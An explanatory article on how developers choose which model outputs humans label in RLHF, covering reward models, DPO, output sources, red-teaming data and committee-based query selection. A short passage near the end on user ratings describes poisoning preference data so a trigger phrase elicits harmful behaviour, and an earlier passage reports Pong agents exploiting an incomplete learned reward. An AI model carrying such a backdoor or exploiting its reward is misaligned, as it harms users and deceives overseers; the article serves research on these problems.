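# Choosing which model outputs humans label in RLHF, and the bias this choice creates

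## How human feedback trains a model, and where outputs are selected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's output and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists two other parts: fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

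A language model can write far more answers than people can read, so people judge only a small sample, which a person or a rule has to select. That sample determines what the reward model can learn about people's preferences.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over outputs $y$ given a prompt $x$, and it has usually been fine-tuned on good example answers before RLHF begins. The policy generates two or more outputs for each prompt. The prompt and its outputs together form a query, and a human compares the outputs. Each comparison is recorded as the prompt, the preferred output $y_w$ and the rejected output $y_l$.

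Next comes the reward model, which gives each output a score $r(x,y)$. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that produces a single number. To connect scores with human choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

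Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all outputs for a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, because only the differences between scores matter.

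Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model puts the rejected output well ahead of the preferred one.

In the last step the policy trains to produce outputs with high scores, under a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

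$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the policy before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over outputs drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

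The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training to this optimum multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a modest error in the reward model can therefore make a rare output common.

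Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the expression for the best policy backwards, for the reward, and obtained $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores, and the loss becomes

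$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones without generating new outputs, so the choice of pairs directly affects the policy. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning usually slightly outperforms DPO in comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple.

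### Once, in rounds, or continuously

The loop can run once or many times. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes three schedules. In offline RLHF, the starting policy generates all the outputs to be labelled before the reward model and policy are trained. Periodic RLHF works in rounds, and the policy from each round generates the outputs for the next. In the paper's experiments, a round was 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons. Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts.

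Commercial labelling looks most like the periodic schedule. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a smaller order costs around $500,000. Teams often have to book the work weeks ahead, and if their latest model is not ready, they pay for judgements on outputs from a model they have little confidence in.

These schedules determine how far the labelled data are on-policy, meaning generated by the current policy. Outputs from any other source, such as an earlier version of the policy, another company's model or a human writer, are off-policy. Reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" strictly, for data from the policy as it stands at the moment of the update. According to Lambert, people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models. Under the strict definition, offline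 data stop being on-policy as soon as the policy is first updated.

### How small the labelled share is

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for today's method with experiments on video games and simulated robots. The researchers showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In simulated robotics, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and on Qbert the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

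A contractor took three to five seconds to label an average query, and Christiano and colleagues put the labour cost of about 5,000 labels at $36, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that further savings on labels would soon stop being worthwhile. Those figures are for short game clips. For language models, the material is longer and the labellers need more skill. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons, each labelled by three to five independent annotators. Responses averaged about 1,700 characters, and the conversations before them about 2,600. Annotators for the science questions had to hold a relevant degree, and those for the code had to have worked as software engineers.

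*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, lists HelpSteer3-Preference as training data for the reward model, along with part of a public collection from Arena (a site where users vote between anonymous models) and some newer human judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a smaller sister model, shows how quickly training can generate outputs. It describes a reinforcement learning run, separate from the RLHF stage, that drew 16 outputs for each of 128 prompts at every step, so 20 steps yield about as many outputs as HelpSteer3-Preference has comparisons.

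Both NVIDIA models were trained with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, instead of a plain scoring model. The Nano report cites several studies in which generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. Generative reward models still have to learn from a limited number of human comparisons.

### Where selection enters

Selection begins with the prompts. Wang and colleagues took theirs from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Rather than sampling at random, they sampled one collection by topic and difficulty, and the other by programming language or natural language. These choices determined the share of Polish or SQL in the data used to train a reward model.

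One or more models must then generate the candidates. Wang and colleagues used 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A developer who labels on-policy data uses the policy itself, but the sampling settings still matter. When generating outputs for labelling, Asghari and colleagues sampled each word-piece from the policy's five most probable options, so that the two outputs in a query would differ enough for a choice between them to be informative. When testing the policy, they always took the most probable word-piece.

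The labeller sees a pair of responses chosen from the candidate pool. The standard online method in the same paper generates sixteen responses to a prompt and selects two at random for labelling. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, so 119 go unlabelled. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions of a small group of reward models differed most. Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule, requiring the two responses to come from different models.

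The last selection happens after humans have labelled the outputs. Wang and colleagues dropped every comparison in which any annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and discarded the comparison if even those three differed widely. They also left ties out of reward model training. Anthropic used a simpler filter in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' data practices, quotes its researchers as keeping only comparisons in which the labeller's preference was stronger than the weakest level on the scale. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and trained on them as an even split.

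This kind of filtering makes annotators appear to agree more than they do. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues attribute this very high score partly to removing outlying judgements and disputed samples. The reward model will still encounter disputed cases when it scores new outputs.

### Two aims for the same labels

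A team with a fixed budget wants each label to improve the reward model as much as possible. This favors unusual or difficult queries, because the reward model learns little from a comparison it already predicts correctly. But the team also wants data that represent the outputs the policy will produce in use, since errors on those outputs will matter, and most of them may be ordinary.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call for examples distributed much as they will be in deployment, but with extra weight on those that are difficult for the reward model. These two aims conflict, and they do not say how much extra weight to give. Suppose 5% of real requests concern tax law and the reward model is poor at them. A rule that selects difficult examples could assign half the labels to tax law. The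 reward model would improve there, but it would have only half the labels for everything else, and its accuracy on the labelled set would no longer indicate its accuracy in use. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful mistakes about tax law are, which formulas for difficulty do not measure.

Often neither aim is met. Casper and colleagues note that labelled data for language models commonly come from whatever conversations people happened to have, with no guarantee that the data match any particular distribution.

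### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

A comparison can be hard to predict for two reasons. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. One answer recommends vinegar, the other recommends citric acid, and the reward model gives each a 50% chance of winning. People may really be divided, since vinegar is already in the cupboard but smells. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or real disagreement in the judgements. A hundred more labels would split about evenly and leave the prediction unchanged. Alternatively, nine in ten people might choose citric acid, but the training data contained nothing about household cleaning. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and a few labels would remove much of it.

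The predicted probability is 50% in both cases, so a team cannot use it to decide whether the query is worth paying for. Several judgements on the same pair give some indication, but it is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues interpret strong disagreement among annotators as a sign that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important, and only the first is a real difference in taste. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model a constant 10% chance that a person answers at random, no matter how obvious the better clip is.

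### What sampling bias means here

The sampling bias discussed here arises when the outputs that humans label differ systematically from the outputs that developers will rely on the reward model to score. RLHF also has the kind of sampling bias usually discussed in surveys, which concerns who answers, because labellers are not a cross-section of the public.

Bias can enter the training loop because the reward model's loss is an average over the labelled comparisons $D$, whereas the policy's objective is an average over outputs that the policy itself generates, and the policy changes throughout training. A reward model can fit the labelled comparisons very well and still be wrong about the policy's outputs. Christiano and colleagues observed this when they collected labels only at the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score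 them, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part. These runs used simulated labels that followed the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the result.

The KL penalty partly prevents a policy from drifting away from the outputs humans compared, and it works best when the reference policy generated those outputs. If they come from a public dataset generated by other models, a policy can stay close to its reference and still be far from anything a human compared. When the model behind the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred outputs. This narrows the gap at the start of training, but the policy then keeps changing while the labelled outputs stay the same. If the new policy generates the next outputs to be labelled, people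 will be judging the kinds of outputs it tends to produce.

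## Where the candidate outputs come from

A rule for choosing queries can only choose among outputs that already exist. If a policy gives a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples include at least one such answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An answer that the policy gives 1% of the time appears in about 2% of pools of two samples and about 15% of pools of sixteen. In the other 85%, no rule can select that answer for a person to label.

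*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this limit in video games. An agent that explores poorly produces clips with little variety, so people can teach it little by comparing them. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that demand a lot of exploration, even with 6,800 labels. A program generated those labels from the game's true score, so human labeling errors did not cause the failure.

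### Samples from the current policy

The simplest source is the policy itself. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each prompt, they drew four samples from one policy and asked a labeller to pick the best, so that someone who had read a long article once could judge four summaries of it. Such samples closely match the outputs the reward model will have to score next.

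Outputs from the same policy also tend to resemble each other, which makes them hard to judge. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled their own queries, they agreed on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers compared pairs of summaries, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs from a single RLHF policy and about 80% of pairs that set a model's summary against a human-written one. Labels on same-policy pairs are therefore noisier, yet the reward model has to distinguish between such outputs while it trains the policy.

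Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep sampling from the policy as it changes. They compared offline collection with an online version in which they retrained the reward model 19 times. The two did equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, with 5,000 labels. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the online policy to the offline one on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). They caution that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labellers is expensive.

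Online collection also caused practical problems. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training broke the whole run, and by the time the team caught a careless labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's judgements. Ziegler and colleagues recommended the periodic schedule instead, in which the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

### Temperature and forced variety

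A team can make samples differ more by raising the temperature. A language model gives each possible next word-piece $i$ a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly sampling favours high scores:

$$P(i) \propto e^{z_i/T}$$

Suppose the most likely next token has a logit two points higher than the runner-up. At a temperature of 1, the model is about 7 times as likely to pick the top token as the runner-up. This ratio rises to about 55 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to just under 3 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the top token, so two samples for the same prompt are identical.

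Raising the sampling temperature makes outputs more varied but lowers their quality. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.7 for Reddit posts and 0.5 for news articles to get better text. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare high-temperature samples, but used a temperature of zero for the final evaluations because it gave better summaries. Their reward model therefore learned partly from mistakes that the final policy would make less often at temperature zero.

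Robots often have deterministic policies, so raising the sampling temperature can't give users different outputs to compare. De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, trained four navigation policies together and added a loss term that penalized them for choosing similar actions. The four then took different paths between the same start and goal, and a user could compare two of them. With few queries, this worked better than comparing short clips from different randomly generated scenes. But as the penalty increased, the policies began to fail at navigation, and beyond a certain strength the success rate fell quickly. The study simulated preferences with a rule that always favoured the path keeping farther from a person, so it did not test whether real users find such pairs easier to judge.

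### Earlier versions and other models

Labels are expensive, so teams rarely throw old ones away. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels they had collected so far. By their published counts, about two-fifths of the roughly 64,700 labels used to train the final reward model involved samples from their second supervised model, which they had since replaced twice. Only 13% compared two samples from the same RLHF policy. The team had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time.

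Training on old outputs helps the reward model recognize poor answers, including mistakes that the current policy no longer makes but could make again. It helps less with choosing between two good answers. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a compromise in which the company trained the reward model on preference data from all rounds, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches. DPO trains the policy directly on the recorded outputs, so outdated ones probably do more harm there than in reward model training.

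The outputs being compared can also come from different models. For Llama 3, Meta used models trained on different mixes of data so that some would be stronger in areas such as code. NVIDIA used 17 models for HelpSteer3-Preference, and the ActiveUltraFeedback method uses 30. Different models give the labeller a clearer choice, but their answers may differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy at the same time, and a single label doesn't show which difference led to the choice. If the models all write alike, even a large pool may never produce the answer that a minority of people would prefer.

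### Human-written outputs

People can supply outputs that no model would produce. In Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, recordings of a human player helped the agent reach parts of a game that it had not found on its own. They report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

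The recordings of human play also provided comparisons that no one had to label. A program paired clips of the agent's early play with random clips of the human's and marked the human's clip as better. This assumes that the human plays better, which was not always true. On Enduro, where the demonstrator was relatively poor and every trained agent surpassed human play, demonstrations made the agent worse.

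Language models can surpass their human examples in the same way. Human-written summaries appear in 44% of the labels used to train Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model. Yet labellers preferred the output of their smaller RLHF model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the human summary 61% of the time. Once labellers usually prefer the policy's output, further comparisons with human summaries provide little information about how to improve it.

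Some human references are also poor. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues used the "highlights" published beside each story as reference summaries, and found that labellers preferred the article's first three sentences. They examined 20 cases in which the highlights did much worse, and found that the highlights left out a key point in 13 and contained information that was not in the article in 10.

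References are still useful as a fixed standard. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human summaries and summaries from one unchanged model. A change in how often labellers preferred the human summaries would have meant that their criteria were drifting, but the rate stayed about the same throughout.

For Llama 3, Meta used human writing more sparingly. Some of the preference data include a third, edited response, ranked above the chosen and rejected ones. An edited response keeps most of the model's text, so it is closer to what the policy can produce than an answer written from scratch would be.

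### Best-of-n samples

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ outputs and humans label the one that the reward model scores highest. This lets people see what the policy might produce after more training without doing that training. It also tends to select the outputs that the reward model overrates, so human labels can correct their scores.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can only reach so far. It can raise the probability of any particular output by a factor of at most $n$, so an answer that the policy gives once in a million tries remains very rare even with $n = 512$. Stiennon and colleagues measured the distance from the original policy as

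$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 1.2 for $n = 8$ and 5.2 for $n = 512$. Their final policies, which they trained with reinforcement learning, had moved 14 to 18 from the supervised model. Labels on best-of-$n$ samples therefore prepare the reward model for only the first part of that movement.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic drew 54,000 of their comparisons from this source, mostly with $n = 16$. The models took longer to answer, and after the workers pointed this out, Anthropic raised their pay.

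Pairs in which both outputs are good are also harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both outputs scored highly. They give three reasons: telling sophisticated outputs apart takes more ability, the training data contained few very good outputs, and two high-scoring outputs usually have similar scores.

### Adversarial conversations

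Ordinary prompts may never lead a model to produce the harmful outputs that a developer most wants to penalize, so Bai and colleagues asked some workers to provoke such outputs deliberately, a practice known as red-teaming. These workers wrote prompts they thought might draw out a harmful reply, then marked the more harmful of two responses. Red-teaming produced about 44,000 of the project's 162,000 comparisons, or 27%, which is probably far higher than the share of ordinary users who try to attack a chatbot.

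Each conversation continued from the response the worker selected. In red-teaming, this was the more harmful response, so the conversation moved step by step towards harm. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models. But workers rarely saw what would have followed the better response, and the researchers believe the design made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advise others to continue conversations from the more beneficial response.

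### Outputs that no policy produced

An algorithm can also construct an output to test the reward model. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a runaway trolley to explain why this could help. Suppose that in nearly every situation a driver meets, one track is empty or the trolley is already heading for the smaller group. A driver who wants to minimize deaths and a driver who refuses to steer towards anyone then make the same choices, so labels on these situations can't distinguish them, however many are collected. One question about the rare situation where a large group is ahead and a smaller one is on the other track would distinguish them.

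Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on random behaviour, to learn how situations begin and what follows each action. It then searches for a sequence of situations and actions $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the sequence's probability under the environment model. The acquisition function $J$ is a formula that scores possible queries by how useful a label would be. Reddy and colleagues used four. One favours sequences on which several reward models disagree, and another favours sequences unlike anything already labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly admires, and the last looks for the lowest, to collect examples of danger. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the answers, and the search starts again.

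In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It began far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Methods that queried the user only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST constructed positions inside the trap, learned to recognize every unsafe position, and produced an agent that never entered one. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that ordinary sampling would miss the trap, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks.

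The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how realistic a query must be. Unrealistic queries were essential in the trap experiment, and a middle setting worked best for recognizing handwritten digits. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions matched, the most realistic setting worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find strange queries hard to interpret, but programs supplied all the labels in these experiments, so the results don't reflect this difficulty. With real people, the case for realism would be stronger than these results suggest. None of the experiments involved generating text.

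### What developers have reported

The best-documented projects updated their sources of candidate outputs on very different schedules. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a collection of over a million comparisons, the largest with a published count.

| Project | What supplied the compared outputs | How often the source changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Four samples from one policy | Continuously in the online version |
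| Stiennon and colleagues | Human summaries, supervised models, best-of-$n$ samples, RLHF policies | From batch to batch, with no fixed plan |
| Bai and colleagues | One or two models: a prompted-style assistant, best-of-16 samples, then RLHF policies | About weekly during a final phase of about five weeks |
| *Llama 2* | Successive versions of the chat model | Over 14 weekly batches of labels |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Two different models for each prompt | After each of six rounds |

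Meta's records for Llama 2 show that as the models generating the outputs improved over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that annotators called nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at areas where the model lagged.

Developers have published much less about newer models. According to *Decoding Alignment*, the 2025 survey of data practices, Anthropic's reports after 2022 give no information on how it selects prompts for human feedback or how many comparisons it collects. Anthropic said it added some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but didn't say how much.

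NVIDIA names the human data it used for Nemotron 3 Super, so readers can tell how old the outputs are. The policy dates from 2026, but its reward model was trained partly on comparisons between outputs from models that were popular in August 2024.

Casper and colleagues want developers to disclose how they select examples for feedback, so that outsiders can judge whether the examples are representative and include enough adversarial cases. When secrecy is justified, they suggest telling auditors instead of the public.

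### Ratings from users of a product

A company with a chatbot can cheaply collect ratings from its users on prompts from real use, which hired labellers can only imitate. But users rate only the answers that the deployed model showed them. A thumbs-up on one answer doesn't show how it compares with another answer to the same prompt, or how users would rate answers that the model never gives.

Only some users choose to rate answers, and their reasons for doing so can distort the result. Suppose 90% of users like an answer, but only 1 in 100 of those who like it rate it, compared with 1 in 20 of those who don't. About 64% of the recorded ratings will be positive. Collecting more ratings won't correct this bias, because the company would need to know how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to respond. If the company trains on the ratings anyway, the next model will give users different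 answers to rate.

Public voting sites avoid part of this problem by showing two answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the site now called Arena, which collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024. The answers came from more than 50 models, so they were not limited to what one company had deployed. The site showed pairs of similarly strong models more often because their ranking was less certain. Participation was still voluntary, people cast fewer than three votes each on average, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Voters also chose their own prompts, and people who visit a site to compare chatbots may not ask what they would ask at work.

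Open participation also makes sabotage easier. Casper and colleagues warn that cost pressure will push companies towards freely sourced user data, which may be biased or deliberately poisoned. For example, an attacker could prefer harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the phrase triggers harmful behaviour in the trained model. They say it is unclear how feasible this is in RLHF, although similar attacks on other kinds of fine-tuning have succeeded with very few examples.

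### Sampling near deployment, with extra hard cases

Casper and colleagues advise staying near the deployment distribution but giving extra weight to examples that are hard for the reward model, which implies using more than one source. The current policy's responses to recent user prompts, sampled at the deployment temperature, come closest to deployment. Best-of-$n$ samples, red-teaming and constructed examples are better sources of hard cases. A team could reserve a fixed share of its labels for the deployment-like responses and use only those to estimate the reward model's accuracy in use, since including the hard cases would make the estimate too low.

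The right mixture of candidate outputs changes during training. Casper and colleagues note that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less diverse, so two samples for the same prompt may differ clearly in the first round but be nearly identical by the fourth. Long conversations take more time to judge, but if a team leaves them out to save money, its reward model will be less reliable for them.

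Casper and colleagues report that diverse, adversarial and uncertain examples have all proved helpful, but nobody has a settled definition of diversity or a dependable way to select for it. Giving hard cases extra weight also requires a way to recognize them before humans label them. The usual measure is the reward model's confidence, but Casper and colleagues warn that confidence measures in deep learning can be unreliable.

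## Uncertainty sampling and committees of reward models

The simplest way to find hard cases before anyone labels them is to look for predictions near 50%. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called this rule uncertainty sampling. They were sorting newswire headlines into categories that each covered less than 0.5% of the collection. If one headline in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, which leaves the classifier no examples to learn from. Lewis and Gale instead trained a first classifier on three known members and used it to score all 319,463 training headlines. They looked up the labels of four headlines with predictions close to 50%, retrained the classifier, and repeated this 249 times. The method reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of effectiveness by up to a factor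 of 500.

Savings that large are unlikely for reward models, because much of the gain came from the categories being rare. Either output in a comparison may be preferred, so labeling a randomly chosen pair usually gives the reward model useful information, except in tasks where most pairs are ties.

Lewis and Gale also describe query by committee, an alternative proposed by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky. This method draws two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels collected so far, and requests a label only where they disagree. Freund and colleagues later proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if a person had labelled every example. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise, that a perfect classifier exists, and that one can draw at random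 from all the classifiers that fit. Human preferences badly violate the first assumption. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, often disagreed with each other about summaries from the same policy.

Committees of reward models use the same idea, but the guarantee therefore does not apply to them. A developer trains several reward models on the same task and measures how much their predictions differ.

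### Three ways to score a query

Suppose a committee has $M$ reward models. For a prompt $x$ with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, member $i$ predicts that a person will prefer $y_1$ with probability $p_i = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big)$. The average of these predictions is $\bar p$. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a single prediction in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's thesis at Oxford, sets out the usual acquisition functions. Three of them, with standard deviation replaced by its square, the variance, are:

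$$\text{predictive entropy} = H(\bar p)$$

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

Mutual information is the committee's total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of its members. This difference measures how much the members disagree, and it equals the expected number of bits the label will reveal about which member is right. Houlsby and colleagues proposed it as an acquisition function in 2011 under the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

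| Predictions of three members | Average | Predictive entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.015 | 0.06 bits |

The pairs in the top two rows both have an average prediction of 0.5, so uncertainty sampling gives both the highest possible score. Variance and mutual information distinguish them. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction, here 1 bit, minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. For predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the members' entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the mutual information is 0.35 bits. For three predictions of 0.5, the members' entropies average 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

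In the kettle example, all three committee members would predict 0.5 if they had learned that opinion is evenly split. If they had learned nothing about household cleaning, they should disagree, but they could also all predict about 0.5 because they had no reason to favour either answer. Their predictions would then not distinguish missing knowledge from a split in opinion. Members can also make the same mistake. Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only if the members differ where data are missing, and reward models fine-tuned from the same language model may not differ enough.

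### The committee in Atari and simulated robotics

Christiano and colleagues used variance across a committee to choose which clips people compared. Their method repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Three reward models train on separate samples of the labelled comparisons. Each sample is as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so it repeats some comparisons and misses about 37% of them.
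2. A program draws random pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, ten times as many as the labeller will see.
3. Each reward model predicts which clip in each pair a person would prefer.
4. The tenth of the pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions goes to the labeller.
5. The new labels join the dataset. The program puts the three models' rewards on a common scale, and their average becomes the reward that trains the agent.

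The pool holds only ten pairs for every query because scoring every possible pair would take too long. A thousand clips make almost 500,000 pairs. Selection therefore keeps the best tenth of a random pool, so it can raise the share of a rare kind of pair by at most a factor of ten, on average.

Christiano and colleagues tested the selection rule by comparing the full method with a version that kept the committee but chose queries at random. Another version used one reward model and random queries, so comparing the three separates the benefit of averaging several models from the benefit of choosing queries. They averaged five runs with 700 labels each on simulated robotics tasks, and three runs with 5,500 labels each on Atari games. A program generated all the labels from the true reward.

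Selecting clips by variance gave mixed results. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it made performance worse on some tasks, and they call the method a crude approximation. Clarke reads the same results as showing gains on some tasks, no significant difference on others, and harm on the rest. Christiano and colleagues present the results as learning curves averaged over three or five runs and give no overall figure for labels saved. Averages over so few runs are weak evidence about small differences, since they also report that training on learned rewards is less stable than training on the true reward. When Ibarz and colleagues extended the method a year later, they went back to choosing clips at random.

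Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of their information, meaning how much the human's answer should improve the agent's behaviour. Variance does not measure this, because three reward models may disagree strongly about two clips even when the answer would not change what the agent does next.

### Testing explanations for the mixed results

Clarke tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. He started on CartPole, a simple task in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. He used a committee of five reward models, and a program answered the queries. BALD and random selection performed about equally well in his first comparison, which averaged 40 runs because fewer runs gave results that were too noisy.

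One possible cause was continuing to train the same reward models as labels arrived. The models then train more on early labels than on late ones, which could distort their uncertainty estimates. Retraining from scratch after every batch reduced the number of labels needed to solve CartPole, but it also helped random selection.

The choice of formula made no significant difference either. Clarke compared BALD, standard deviation, predictive entropy and the variation ratio, which is one minus the probability of the more likely answer. He also tried BALD with uncertainty estimated from a single network's repeated predictions, with random parts of the network switched off each time. None of these beat random selection in CartPole.

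Clarke tested whether the committee's estimates were useful at all by filling half the pool with copies of one pair of clips. Random selection then needed many more labels to solve the task, because it wasted labels on the copies. BALD did about as well as before, because a second label on the same pair would have added little information. The estimates were therefore useful, at least for avoiding exact repeats.

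Clarke concluded that CartPole was too easy, because an agent could solve it with about 30 labels. He cited earlier work on images in which BALD showed no advantage before about the 50th label. Random selection may therefore provide enough labels to solve the task before a committee has enough data to estimate its uncertainty.

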